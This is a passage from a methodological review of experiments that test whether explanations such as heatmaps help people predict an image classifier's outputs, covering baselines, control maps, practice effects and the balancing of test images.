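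In the first experiment, workers chose the right label 73 percent of the time with heatmaps and 81 percent without. The two conditions used different pictures, and 36 of the 45 workers took part in both. Shen and Huang fixed both problems in a second experiment, which used the same 200 new pictures in both conditions and different workers in each. Accuracy was again lower with heatmaps, 63 percent compared with 73 percent without them.

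Shen and Huang sorted the second experiment's pictures by the probable cause of the error:

| Probable cause of the error | Pictures | With heatmaps | Without heatmaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The classifier looked at only part of the object | 44 | 57% | 52% |
| It chose another object in the picture | 20 | 74% | 71% |
| It confused classes that look alike | 112 | 66% | 84% |
| It relied on the background or scene | 18 | 41% | 59% |
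| The true label was itself wrong | 6 | 67% | 77% |

The losses on lookalike classes and on backgrounds were statistically significant in both experiments. Heatmaps seemed to help a little when the classifier had relied on part of an object or labeled a different object, as one would expect because they show where to look, but these gains were not significant.

Workers who saw no heatmaps may have reached their high accuracy without understanding the classifier. The other options were random, so workers could often rule them out by looking at the picture. If a classifier has mistaken a husky for something else, "wolf" is a much better guess than a random household object. The heatmaps may have drawn attention away from this strategy. Shen and Huang offer other explanations. The maps may be inaccurate, especially when the classifier is wrong, people may find them hard to read, or the five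 maps on one page could have interfered with each other.

Im and colleagues compared the two test screens directly, showing photographs to people with machine-learning experience. In one of their tasks, participants studied two classifiers for detecting buses and trains, then judged which was more likely to be right about a new picture. Some saw heatmaps only in training, and others also saw them during the test. The heatmaps came from SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or an "oracle", a set of maps that the researchers drew so that the difference between the two classifiers' maps always indicated the right answer.

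Participants who saw the oracle maps during the test were right only 75.6 percent of the time, compared with 67.8 percent for people who had no heatmaps. Leakage can raise scores only if people notice the pattern, and many of these participants apparently didn't. With SmoothGrad, accuracy was 80.0 percent when the maps appeared only in training and 48.9 percent when they also appeared during the test.

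None of these results differed significantly from the group without heatmaps once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. They recruited only 43 people for seven groups, so they could have missed even large effects. The task also differs from forward prediction because participants judged which classifier was right instead of predicting what either would output.

When participants described how they had answered, 39 percent of those who had heatmaps only in training said they had matched the new picture to similar examples, compared with 6 percent of those who also had heatmaps at the test. The second group mostly described reading the heatmap for each picture, and Im and colleagues suspect that this led participants to miss simple patterns across pictures.

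### Keeping training examples in view

If the explanation is absent at test, participants have to rely on what they learned earlier, and they may have forgotten some of it. Hase and Bansal suspected this happened in their own experiments. To reduce the problem, Colin and colleagues keep the current session's examples in view during the test. They leave out examples from earlier sessions to avoid filling the screen, so by the last test participants can see only a third of the pictures they have studied.

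The computer model in *CoAX* shows why this could matter. It assumes that people judge a new case $x$ by comparing it with remembered examples. The weight of an example $x'$ is

$$S(x,x') = e^{-\alpha d(x,x') + A}, \qquad A = -\lambda \ln \Delta t$$

where $d$ is the difference between the two cases, $\alpha$ is how sensitive the person is to differences, and $\Delta t$ is the time since they saw the example. The probability that they predict a given output is the share of the total weight that belongs to examples with that output. Bin Rawshan and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5, a value from earlier research on memory. An example from four minutes ago then has half the weight of an equally similar one from one minute ago. If $A$ falls below a certain threshold, the person can't recall the example at all.

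Participants don't have to remember training examples that stay visible during the test, but they can find the training picture most like the new one and copy its output without working out a rule. This could raise accuracy in the baseline condition too, since that group can also look back at its examples. An experiment with visible examples is still a better test of what people can infer from the evidence, because hiding the examples means that the results also depend on memory.

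### Guesses, feedback and true labels

Researchers also have to decide whether participants guess each output during training before they see it. Bin Rawshan and colleagues required a guess because it forces people to think about each case, and their pilot studies suggested it helped. Colin and colleagues showed the output straight away. Guessing first may help people learn from the outputs alone, which could leave less for an explanation to add, or it may encourage them to study the explanation more closely. Neither experiment compared the two procedures.

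If participants guess during training, each group should guess equally often. In the *CoAX* experiment, people with explanations guessed twice per training trial, before and after seeing the explanation, while the baseline group guessed once. Some of the difference between the groups could therefore come from the extra practice.

During training, Bin Rawshan and colleagues gave participants the AI's output as feedback, not the true answer. They gave no feedback during the test because it would have turned every trial into another training trial.

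Showing participants the true label can change the task. Shen and Huang told workers the true class and that the classifier had got it wrong. With 1,000 possible classes, workers still had to predict which wrong label it had chosen. In a two-class experiment like Colin and colleagues', the same information would give away the answer, since the classifier can only have labelled a misclassified husky "wolf".

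Colin and colleagues also avoid showing true labels during training. Labels shown only then wouldn't give away the test answers, but they could still affect what people learn. Someone who sees each leaf's family along with the classifier's output may learn to recognize the families and then answer with the true class. However, the labels would also show them which outputs were errors, which a developer looking for faults in a classifier would usually know.

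## Measuring what people learn without an explanation

High prediction accuracy doesn't show that an explanation helped, because people also learn a classifier's habits from labelled examples alone. The baseline groups of Colin and colleagues saw only pictures and outputs, and guessing would have given them 50 percent:

| Baseline accuracy | After 5 training pictures | After 10 | After 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
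| Leaves | 70.1% | 76.8% | 78.6% |
| Huskies and wolves | 55.7% | 66.2% | 62.9% |
| Foxes | 58.8% | 62.2% | 58.8% |

People reached 70 percent accuracy after seeing only five labelled leaves, even though the researchers had chosen two plant families that people can't tell apart by leaf shape. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, which used movie reviews and census records, people also predicted about 70 percent of a model's outputs after studying 16 examples without explanations. Always giving the true answer would have scored 50 percent.

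Comparing raw accuracies across experiments is misleading when the baselines differ. People who trained with Gradient × Input maps predicted 79.6 percent of the leaf classifier's outputs, averaged over the three sessions, and people who trained with Grad-CAM predicted 82.5 percent of the husky classifier's. These scores are close, but the baseline was 75.2 percent for the leaves and 61.6 percent for the huskies, so Gradient × Input added 4.5 percentage points and Grad-CAM added 20.9.

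### How people can predict without knowing the rule

According to one psychological theory, people classify new things by comparing them with remembered examples, without working out a rule. Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed that a new item brings similar stored items to mind. Robert Nosofsky later extended their theory into the generalized context model. In an example from *The generalized context model* (2012), a person remembers all the sparrows, robins and ostriches they have seen, and calls a new animal a bird if it is similar enough to some of them.

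The model describes each item by its values on a number of features. The distance between items $i$ and $j$, in the form that *Recency is sufficient for reconciling categorisation and memory* gives, is

$$d_{ij} = \sum_m w_m\,|x_{im} - x_{jm}|$$

where $x_{im}$ is the value of item $i$ on feature $m$, and $w_m$ is the attention that the person pays to that feature. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Similarity falls exponentially with distance:

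$$s_{ij} = e^{-c\,d_{ij}}$$

The number $c$ sets how quickly it falls. The probability that the person puts item $i$ in category $J$ is the share of the total similarity that comes from stored examples of $J$:

$$P(J \mid i) = \frac{\sum_{j \in J} s_{ij}}{\sum_{k} s_{ik}}$$

The computer model of Bin Rawshan and colleagues uses the same rule and adds forgetting.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a participant has stored two training pictures, a husky on grass that the classifier labeled "husky" and a wolf on snow that it labeled "wolf". Each picture has two features, the animal and the background. Two pictures differ by 0 on a feature if they match and by 1 if they don't. Let $c$ be 4. The new picture is a husky on snow, which the classifier labels "wolf".

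The new picture matches the first stored picture on the animal and the second on the background. With equal attention to both features, each distance is 0.5 and each similarity is $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14, so the participant is equally likely to give either answer. The other rows of the table show the results for unequal attention.

| Attention to animal | Attention to background | Similarity to husky on grass | Similarity to wolf on snow | Probability of answering "wolf" |
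| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 8% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 92% |

A heatmap that highlights the snow during training could move a participant from the first or second row to the third. It would change the answer only by changing which features the participant compares, without adding an example or stating a rule. *The generalized context model* describes similarity as dependent on context in this way, so that a human and a mannequin are very alike if one attends to their shape but very unlike if one attends to whether they are alive.

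Another example can have much the same effect as the heatmap. Suppose the participant in the second row, who attends mostly to the animal, also sees a training picture of a husky on snow with the output "wolf". If that picture matches the new one on both features, its similarity is 1, and the probability of answering "wolf" rises from 8 to 70 percent, even though the participant still pays little attention to the background. A baseline condition has to measure this kind of learning, since everyone in the experiment sees the examples.

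Some evidence suggests that people can classify new cases well in this way. In *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, Nosofsky reanalysed an experiment in which people learned to sort descriptions of people into two clubs by age, education and marital status. The participants were most confident about the most typical description of each club, which they had never seen in training. A version of the exemplar model with a single adjustable number, which stores no summary of either club, predicted the order of their ratings closely, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Their confidence therefore does not necessarily mean that they had worked out a summary of each club.

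This means that in forward-prediction experiments, correct answers about new pictures are weak evidence that a participant could state the classifier's rule. People may still form rules, as other psychologists have proposed.

### What each comparison group removes

In the baseline condition, people see the same examples without explanations, so researchers can separate the effect of the explanations from what people learn from the examples alone. Hase and Bansal wrote in 2020 that no earlier forward-prediction study had made this comparison.

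The difference from the baseline still includes more than the effect of the information in the explanation. A coloured overlay may make the task more interesting, or make people look at each picture for longer. Colin and colleagues report the average total time people spent with each attribution method, but not the times for the groups without one, so extra study time remains a possible cause of the difference from the baseline. It is a less likely cause of the differences between methods. On the huskies, the Grad-CAM group was the most accurate and also the fastest, averaging 169 seconds, compared with 208 to 221 seconds for the other methods.

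To deal with this problem, Colin and colleagues added a control explanation, a bottom-up saliency map, which marks the parts of a photograph that stand out from their surroundings, for instance through colour or brightness. Unlike a gradient saliency map, it depends only on the photograph and would be the same for any classifier. If a heatmap helps only because it makes people pay more attention to the task, the control map should help about as much.

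However, a bottom-up saliency map also directs people's attention. A dark dog on white snow is striking, so the map might highlight the dog and push participants towards the second row of the table above, where they would do worse than with no map. In another photograph, the bright snow might stand out more, and the map would highlight the right thing by accident. Subtracting the control group's score removes both the effect of extra engagement and the effect of looking at striking regions, which can be positive or negative. If looking at striking regions lowers the control group's score, comparing a real heatmap only with the control will make the heatmap seem more helpful than it is.

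Random maps would not consistently draw attention to striking objects, but participants may not believe that they are explanations. A participant who sees blobs in the sky in one picture and on a tree in the next may decide that the overlay is meaningless and ignore it. If participants ignore the maps, the group will behave like the baseline group. Random maps should at least match the real ones in colour, smoothness and size of highlighted area.

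A map from another image meets those requirements because the same attribution method produced it. The experimenter shows the photograph of the husky with the heatmap from a different photograph. The borrowed map was not made for this picture, but it may still contain some information about the classifier. If Grad-CAM usually highlights the bottom of the photograph, where the snow lies, a map borrowed from another snowy picture will also highlight snow. The difference in prediction accuracy between real and borrowed maps then measures what people gain from a map's fit to its own picture, but not what they gain from the general pattern of the maps.

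Swapping maps only among pictures with the output "wolf" preserves any typical difference between "wolf" maps and "husky" maps, whereas swapping them across all the pictures removes it. Colin and colleagues tested neither random nor swapped maps, so their results can't separate these effects.

Deliberately degraded heatmaps serve the narrower purpose of isolating the effect of highlighting the right place. Baer and colleagues shifted the highlighted region by different amounts and kept the heatmap's appearance the same. Their experiment had no group without heatmaps, so it measured the effect of making a heatmap less accurate but could not show how much people benefit from having one.

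### Whether uninformative heatmaps hurt

In Colin and colleagues' experiments, the control maps had Utility scores of 0.95 for the huskies, 1.02 for the leaves and 0.94 for the foxes, so the control group did slightly better than the baseline group on the leaves and worse on the other two. It was ahead in four of the nine individual sessions. Colin and colleagues still concluded that the control maps made people worse at predicting the classifier, and took this as a sign that a wrong explanation is worse than none.

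The researchers ran an analysis of variance on each set of pictures. This produces a number called $F$, which compares the differences between the groups' averages with the spread of scores within the groups. For the huskies and the leaves, $F$ was large enough to show that the eight groups (baseline, control and six attribution methods) did not all perform equally well. The analysis doesn't show which groups differed, so the success of Grad-CAM and other methods could account for the whole result. For the foxes, the analysis found no significant differences among the groups, so the control's lowest score, 0.94, has no statistical support.

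For the huskies and the leaves, Colin and colleagues followed up with Tukey's test, which compares pairs of groups and adjusts for the number of comparisons. They name the methods that were significantly better than the baseline but give no result for the control. For the huskies, their other results imply that the control group did not differ significantly from the baseline. Integrated Gradients is not among the significant methods, although its group scored 9.5 points above the baseline. The control group scored only 3.0 points below the baseline, and because the groups were nearly equal in size, this smaller difference could not be significant either.

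The published averages and $F$ values also allow an estimate of the uncertainty, assuming about 30 people in each group. By this estimate, a person's overall accuracy typically differed from their group's average by about 14 points for the huskies, 10 for the leaves and 11 for the foxes. The last column below gives approximate 95 percent confidence intervals based on these figures.

| Pictures | Baseline accuracy | Control accuracy | Difference in points | Approximate interval |
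| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huskies and wolves | 61.6% | 58.6% | −3.0 | −10 to +4 |
| Leaves | 75.2% | 76.7% | +1.6 | −3 to +7 |
| Foxes | 59.9% | 56.1% | −3.8 | −9 to +2 |

All three intervals include zero. The average of the three differences is a drop of 1.8 points, with an interval from about −5 to +2. The control maps may have done some harm, but these experiments don't establish it.

The wording of the claim is a separate problem, because an uninformative explanation isn't necessarily wrong. A bottom-up saliency map may correctly highlight the snow by chance. To test whether wrong explanations do harm, researchers would need maps that reliably highlight something the classifier ignores, such as the dog's face in every husky picture.

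The control results are more useful for judging whether engagement explains the benefit of real heatmaps. On the huskies, the interval suggests that an overlay unrelated to the classifier adds at most about 4 points, far less than the 20.9 that Grad-CAM added. The evidence against engagement as the explanation is weaker for the leaves, where the control group did slightly better than the baseline group and the real heatmaps helped less. Integrated Gradients was significantly better than the baseline there, by 8.3 points, but it led the control by only 6.7. Grad-CAM's 7.4-point lead over the baseline was not significant, so the smaller lead of Integrated Gradients over the control was not significant either.

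### Testing the same people before and after explanations

Hase and Bansal instead used each participant as their own baseline. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and tested them in person. Ten returned for a second test with a different dataset and explanation method. The study included 39 tests in total. One model classified excerpts from movie reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from a census record whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

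The forward-prediction test had four phases:

1. Participants studied 16 examples with the true labels and the model's outputs, but no explanations.
2. They predicted the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new cases, depending on how much time they had.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same cases as in the second phase.

Participants could not look back at the examples while predicting. Hase and Bansal measured the benefit of an explanation as participants' accuracy in the fourth phase minus their accuracy in the second.

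The study tested five explanation methods. LIME listed the words or attributes that contributed most to the output, with their weights. Anchor gave a rule that makes the same output very likely whenever it applies. The Decision Boundary method showed a series of small edits that would change the output. The Prototype method showed the most similar case from a set of typical cases the model had learned. The Composite method combined all four explanations. The forward-prediction results below pool the two kinds of data. Participants' average accuracy before they saw explanations was 69.7 percent.

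| Method | Change in points | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | +5.7 | −3.4 to +14.8 |
| Anchor | +0.9 | −9.6 to +11.3 |
| Decision Boundary | −0.9 | −12.8 to +11.0 |
| Composite | −2.1 | −10.6 to +6.4 |
| Prototype | −2.6 | −12.2 to +7.0 |

None of these changes is statistically significant. Hase and Bansal also ran a counterfactual test, in which people saw a case and the model's output for it, then predicted the output for an edited version. The Prototype method raised accuracy in this test by 9.5 points, a significant gain. They suggest its explanations may help only when people can see them beside the case in question.

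LIME raised accuracy on the census records by 11.3 points (p = .014) when the forward and counterfactual tests were combined and the two kinds of data were analyzed separately. This was the only significant result among ten combinations of method and data. A strict correction for ten comparisons would require a p-value below .005, so the evidence for LIME is suggestive at best.

By the last phase of Hase and Bansal's experiment, participants have studied the examples twice and attempted every test case once. Hase and Bansal therefore go too far when they write that any improvement in this phase is "attributable only to the addition of explanations". Colin and colleagues object that everyone went through the two rounds in the same order, so practice could heavily bias the results. For this reason, they assigned different people to each condition in their own study.

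How much practice would help in this design is hard to say. In Nosofsky's version of the exemplar model, each stored example counts in proportion to how often the person has seen it. Seeing all 16 examples a second time doubles every term in the numerator and the denominator, so the predicted answers stay the same. Practice would have to work in some other way, perhaps by restoring forgotten examples or by giving people time to discover which features matter. Both are plausible, particularly since some participants told Hase and Bansal that they found it hard to retain what they had learned. (*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) later reduced this problem by alternating between training and test.)

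Colin and colleagues' baseline groups give a rough idea of how large such an effect could be. Their accuracy rose by 10.5 points on the huskies and 6.7 on the leaves between the first and second sessions. These people were studying new examples, and the test pictures changed too. Still, the gain on the huskies is nearly as large as the 11.3 points for LIME on the census records, the biggest improvement that Hase and Bansal found for any explanation.

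The objection weakens the main finding less, that most of the explanations did not clearly help. Practice would normally raise the second score and make useless explanations look useful, yet three of the five forward-prediction changes were negative, and the average of the five was only 0.2 points. Practice could still have hidden some harm, if the explanations confused people about as much as practice helped them, and fatigue could have hidden a benefit. Participants may also have remembered and repeated their first answers, which would pull every change towards zero.

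Practice is also unlikely to explain the differences between methods, because every group had the same amount. If practice alone had raised LIME's score on the census records, it should have raised the other four methods' scores by about as much, but they rose by only 0.3 to 5.3 points. However, the confidence intervals are too wide to rule out chance as the reason for LIME's lead.

People differ a lot in how well they predict, and comparing each person with themselves removes much of that variation. Hase and Bansal had about four tests for each combination of method and data, so they would have learned almost nothing from comparing separate groups of four people. Because both rounds use the same cases, a change in accuracy can't come from easier questions.

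Gains in before-and-after comparisons can come from regression to the mean, in which people who score unusually badly the first time tend to do better the second time regardless of what happens in between. Hase and Bansal checked for this and found that the conditions with the largest gains had started above the overall average, or in one case about one point below it, so bad luck in the first round is unlikely to explain their improvement.

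Adding a group that studies the examples a second time without explanations would separate the effect of practice from that of the explanation. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ are a group's accuracies in the two rounds, the estimate becomes

$$(A_2 - A_1)_{\text{with explanations}} - (A_2 - A_1)_{\text{without}}$$

For example, if accuracy rose from 70 to 78 percent with explanations and from 70 to 75 percent without them, practice would account for 5 points of the 8-point gain and the explanations for the other 3. This design keeps the advantage of comparing people with themselves. To also remove the effect of extra engagement, a researcher could show the second group control maps instead of bare examples in the second round.

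## Choosing images so that prior knowledge does not give the answer

Suppose a classifier labels pictures as husky or wolf and is right on 90 percent of the test pictures. A participant who ignores the training trials and correctly names the animal in each picture will match 90 percent of the classifier's outputs without learning anything about it. If the classifier is wrong on half the test pictures, the same participant will match only 50 percent, which is no better than guessing. The experimenter can therefore control how much prior knowledge helps by choosing the test pictures.

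Let $a$ be the share of test pictures on which a two-class classifier is right, and $h$ the share on which the participant can name the true class. If the participant's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, someone who always answers with the class they see will match the classifier with probability

$$P(\text{match}) = a\,h + (1-a)(1-h)$$

The first term covers pictures that the person and the classifier both get right. The second covers pictures that both get wrong, since with only two classes they must give the same wrong answer. With $a = 0.9$, a person who can always name the animal scores 90 percent, and one who can name it 80 percent of the time scores 74 percent. With $a = 0.5$, the score is 50 percent whatever $h$ is, so the experimenter doesn't need to know how expert the participants are.

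Balancing the set does not fully remove the effect of prior knowledge if people and classifiers misclassify the same images. If both label a blurred wolf as a husky, a participant can predict the classifier's answer from the image alone, and enough such images will raise the score above 50 percent.

Hase and Bansal balanced their test cases for this reason in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, but not everyone does. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) describes a forward-prediction test with 20 texts from each of two datasets, chosen so that every classifier was right on 80 to 90 percent of them. A participant who could classify the texts correctly would have scored 80 to 90 percent without any explanation, so an explanation could have raised that score by at most 10 to 20 percentage points.

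Balancing correct and incorrect outputs isn't enough if the classifier gives one label more often than the other. If it outputs "wolf" for 70 percent of the test pictures, a participant who always answers "wolf" scores 70 percent. Using equal numbers of huskies labelled "husky", huskies labelled "wolf", wolves labelled "wolf" and wolves labelled "husky" fixes this. A participant who always names the animal shown, always names the other animal or always gives the same answer then scores 50 percent.

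### Belief projection

People tend to guess that a classifier will give a picture the same label they would. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, call this belief projection. They told participants that a robot had learned to classify pictures but sometimes made mistakes. Participants then saw 150 ImageNet photographs and, without feedback, chose which of two labels, such as "barn" and "flagpole", the robot would give each one.

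The classifier was right on 50 of the photographs and wrong on 100. Someone who recognized everything and always projected their own answer onto the classifier would therefore predict all of the correct outputs and none of the wrong ones, scoring 33 percent overall. The 76 people who saw no explanations came fairly close to this pattern, predicting 85.3 percent of the correct outputs and 32.5 percent of the wrong ones.

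To measure familiarity, seven other people rated whether they could match pictures of each pair of categories to the right labels. The more familiar the pair, the better participants predicted the classifier when it was right and the worse they did when it was wrong. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that participants project their own beliefs onto the classifier. The same result would appear if participants simply assumed that classifiers are usually right, because they would then answer with the true label whenever they knew it. Either way, people with no information about a classifier will do well on images it classifies correctly.

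Another 66 participants saw heatmaps and helpful example pictures while they answered. They predicted 44.0 percent of the wrong outputs, 11.4 points more than the group without explanations, but only 78.9 percent of the correct ones, 6.4 points less. So they expected errors more often, even when the output was correct. In a set with two wrong outputs for every correct one, expecting more errors raises a person's score even if they can't tell which outputs are wrong. In a balanced set, the gains and losses cancel out.

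People sometimes project their own answers onto a classifier less than they should. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't You See My Neighbor?*, asked 149 people to predict whether a classifier would label pictures as related to baseball. The classifier was right on 14 of the 20 pictures in each block, so a participant who assumed it was always right would have scored 14. In the first block, the two groups averaged 12.0 and 12.3, although participants recognized about 98 percent of the pictures correctly. They lost points by trying to guess where the classifier would fail.

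Half of Glasgow and colleagues' design tested a kind of explanation by example. From the second block on, one group also saw the four pictures most similar to the test picture according to features inside the classifier. In the last block, this group averaged 14.3 correct predictions, and the group without the extra pictures averaged 12.8. The difference between the groups is clear, but someone who assumed that the classifier never makes mistakes would have scored 14, only 0.3 below the better group.

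### Huskies, leaves and foxes

Colin and colleagues handled prior knowledge differently in each of their three image sets. For the huskies and wolves, they used the same type of network as Ribeiro and colleagues and similarly biased photographs. They chose test pictures so that the classifier was right on half of them. A participant who names the animal should therefore score about 50 percent, while one who has noticed that the classifier relies on snow and grass can get nearly everything right. This is the only set for which the researchers knew the classifier's rule in advance.

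Each test has seven pictures, so correct and incorrect classifier outputs can't be balanced exactly within a session, as they could be with eight. Someone who always names the animal in the picture scores 57 percent if the classifier is right on four pictures and 43 percent if it is right on three. The baseline group scored 55.7 percent in the first husky session, which is about what people would get by naming the animal in a session with four correct outputs.

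For the second set, Colin and colleagues wanted classes that participants wouldn't know, so they chose two plant families, Betulaceae (including birches) and Celastraceae (including spindle trees), from an existing collection of leaf images. Leaf shape doesn't separate these families, so participants had to look at finer features such as the veins and the edge. The task resembles a real one, since palaeobotanists want to know which leaf features classifiers use that botanists have missed.

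The paper is inconsistent about whether the leaves were also balanced between correct and incorrect outputs. According to the main text, the researchers "did not explicitly try to control for prior knowledge" in this experiment because they did not expect workers on Mechanical Turk to be botanists. The appendix describes this balancing as a general feature of the design and does not exempt the leaves.

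The share of images the classifier gets wrong matters more because of what participants learn during the experiment than because of what they know at the start. Participants who can't tell the families apart can't use the true family to predict the classifier's output, however accurate the classifier is. But if the classifier is nearly always right, they can learn the families from its outputs almost as well as from true labels, and then predict well without learning where it goes wrong. If the classifier were wrong on 50 percent of the images, knowing the true families would not help, and participants would have to learn the classifier's own patterns to score well.

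The third set is meant to represent the failures of an ordinary classifier. Colin and colleagues used a network already trained on ImageNet, and they considered prior knowledge a major problem with this dataset because people can name most of the objects in the photographs. To balance the set, they needed two classes that the network often mislabelled, and they chose the kit fox and the red fox. They told participants that the AI was imperfect and that it had output "Red fox" half the time and "Kit fox" the other half. This stops participants from using trials to work out how common each output is.

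Heatmaps helped participants with the huskies and the leaves but not with the foxes. We can't tell why from these image sets, because they differ in several ways at once. The husky classifier follows one coarse rule that is easy to put into words. The leaf classifier seems to use fine detail, and nobody knows what rule, if any, separates the foxes. The classifiers also differ, and participants were not equally likely to recognize the classes in each set.

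### A test with cats and horses

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) chose images for which predicting the classifier's output was neither trivial nor hopeless. The classifier could detect 20 kinds of object, several of which could appear in the same photograph. It computed a score between 0 and 1 for each kind and reported the object if the score passed a threshold. The researchers deliberately kept the classifier below the best available accuracy because they wanted to know whether people could learn its weaknesses.

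The 64 participants, all with a technical background, each judged the same 14 test pictures, seven for cats and seven for horses. For each picture, they predicted whether the classifier would detect the animal. They also listed features they thought the classifier responded to or ignored, and rated their confidence. They earned £8 plus 50 pence for each correct prediction.

Alqaraawi and colleagues showed participants 12 example pictures, with the classifier's results, beside each test picture. They chose the examples most similar to the test picture, measuring similarity by the angle between the lists of numbers that the network's second-to-last layer computes for the two pictures. Each group of 12 contained six correct detections, three misses (the classifier didn't detect an animal that was there) and three false alarms (it detected an animal that wasn't there). Because the mix was always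 the same, participants couldn't work out the answer by counting examples.

The test pictures were drawn at random from those with mid-range scores. In pilot studies, participants found pictures with high scores easy to predict and those close to the threshold almost impossible. For each animal, the draw included three correct detections, two misses and two false alarms.

Half of the participants saw heatmaps, made by layerwise relevance propagation, on the examples but never on the test picture. Independently of this, half saw bar charts of the classifier's scores. People with heatmaps predicted 60.7 percent of the results correctly, compared with 55.1 percent for people without them (p = 0.045), a difference of about 0.8 pictures out of 14. The bar charts had no significant effect, and neither the heatmaps nor the bar charts changed people's confidence.

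The heatmaps also affected which features participants mentioned. Among participants with heatmaps, 84 percent of the features mentioned were ones a heatmap can point to, such as ears or legs, compared with 55 percent among those without. Participants without heatmaps wrote more about the background and colour. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that heatmaps may draw attention away from properties such as contrast, which can affect the output but have no location to highlight.

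Participants showed the same bias as those in the study by Yang and colleagues. They expected the classifier to be right on 67 percent of the pictures, but it was right on only 43 percent. They correctly predicted 79.4 percent of the correct detections, 46.9 percent of the false alarms and 36.7 percent of the misses.

The paper's conclusion gives different figures, 49.2 percent for false alarms and 43.8 percent for misses. These look like the results for the people with heatmaps alone, since they fit that group's overall score of 60.7 percent. If so, the results for the people without heatmaps follow by subtraction:

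| Classifier's result | Pictures | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct detection | 6 | about 79% | about 80% |
| False alarm | 4 | about 45% | 49% |
| Miss | 4 | about 30% | 44% |

On this reading, most of the benefit came from four pictures of animals that the classifier failed to detect, so one or two unusual pictures could account for much of it. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution against drawing conclusions about particular kinds of result, because they did not fully counterbalance the order of the tasks.

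A larger problem is that the set contains no correct rejections, where the animal is absent and the classifier doesn't detect it. The classifier therefore reported a detection for ten of the 14 pictures, and someone who answered "detected" every time would have scored 71 percent, well above the average with heatmaps. Participants evidently didn't notice the imbalance, so it doesn't explain the difference between the groups, but it does make 50 percent the wrong benchmark for what a person could score without understanding the classifier.

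The next table compares how well two simple strategies would do with different choices of pictures.

| Test pictures | Classifier is right | Score for naming what is there | Score for always giving the more common output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal numbers of all four combinations | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Glasgow and colleagues | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Alqaraawi and colleagues | 43% | 43% | 71% |
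| Yang and colleagues | 33% | 33% | not applicable, since the two labels change |

In Yang and colleagues' set, a participant who recognized every picture and always chose the other label would have scored 67 percent, a weakness that the table doesn't show.

### Synthetic images with known features

Researchers can generate pictures of things nobody has seen before instead of selecting photographs. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, built two abstract animals, Peeky and Stretchy, from eight blocks each. A Peeky has one pair of legs tucked inwards, and a Stretchy has that pair pointing outwards. Participants have no earlier beliefs about either animal, and a short video is enough to make them experts on both.

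The researchers built two biases into the pictures. In a narrow range of leg positions, the animal could be either a Stretchy or a Peeky. Stretchies in this range were more often red and Peekies more often blue, so a classifier could be more accurate if it used colour. The blocks also tended to be round in obvious Stretchies and cubic in obvious Peekies, but their shape did not help to classify ambiguous animals. The background and the animal's posture were unrelated to its kind.

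A classifier trained on biased images may not use the bias, so Sixt and colleagues checked by changing one attribute at a time and running the classifier again. They recorded how often the classifier's output flipped and how much of the change in its score a linear relationship with the attribute could explain ($R^2$, where 1 means all of it).

In the main study, 240 people each saw one of three displays, and 192 remained after exclusions. The first group saw the baseline, a grid of 50 pictures sorted by the classifier's score. The second saw counterfactuals, series of pictures in which an animal gradually changes until the classifier's output flips. The third saw concepts, presented as sets of pictures with the matching regions highlighted. Participants then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier.

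| Attribute | Outputs that flipped | $R^2$ | Correct judgements, baseline | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leg position | 41.7% | 0.93 | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour | 7.1% | 0.75 | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.31 | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | 2.6% | 0.01 | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | about 3.5% | 0.00 | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
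| All five | | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Overall, counterfactuals were not significantly better than the plain grid. They helped people spot the colour bias, but more people wrongly thought that the background mattered, because the counterfactuals also changed the background colour very slightly and some participants noticed. Sixt and colleagues knew which features the classifier used, so they could tell which participants were wrong and trace the mistake, which they could not have done with photographs of foxes.

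The concepts group scored below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Many participants assumed that a relevant feature would be highlighted completely and in every picture. Highlighting also can't distinguish between attributes in the same place. If a map marks the animal's whole body, the classifier might be using its colour, shape or posture. Ordinary heatmaps have the same limitation, although Sixt and colleagues didn't test any.

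This was not a forward-prediction experiment, because participants did not predict the classifier's outputs. The classifier was right on 96.7 percent of its test pictures, and the tutorial taught participants to tell the initially unfamiliar Peeky and Stretchy apart, so with randomly drawn pictures they could have predicted nearly every output by naming the animal. To adapt the study for forward prediction, the experimenter would need to generate many animals whose legs and colour suggest different classes, which is much easier than finding suitable photographs.

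Baer and colleagues simulated the classifier as well as the data, so they didn't need to check what a trained network had learned. They chose graphs over images because people looking at an image can rely on visual intuition when an explanation is poor. In their view, this weakens earlier studies of whether more accurate explanations help people, all of which used tasks where intuition could make up for a poor explanation. The resulting task was hard, and even with fully correct heatmaps, only some participants predicted well above chance.

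Synthetic pictures also leave out much of what makes photographs difficult. Sixt and colleagues argue that a method that fails on their simple animals would probably fail on photographs with similarly overlapping features. But a method that works on an animal made of eight blocks may still be useless on a photograph of a fox in long grass.

### What careful selection costs

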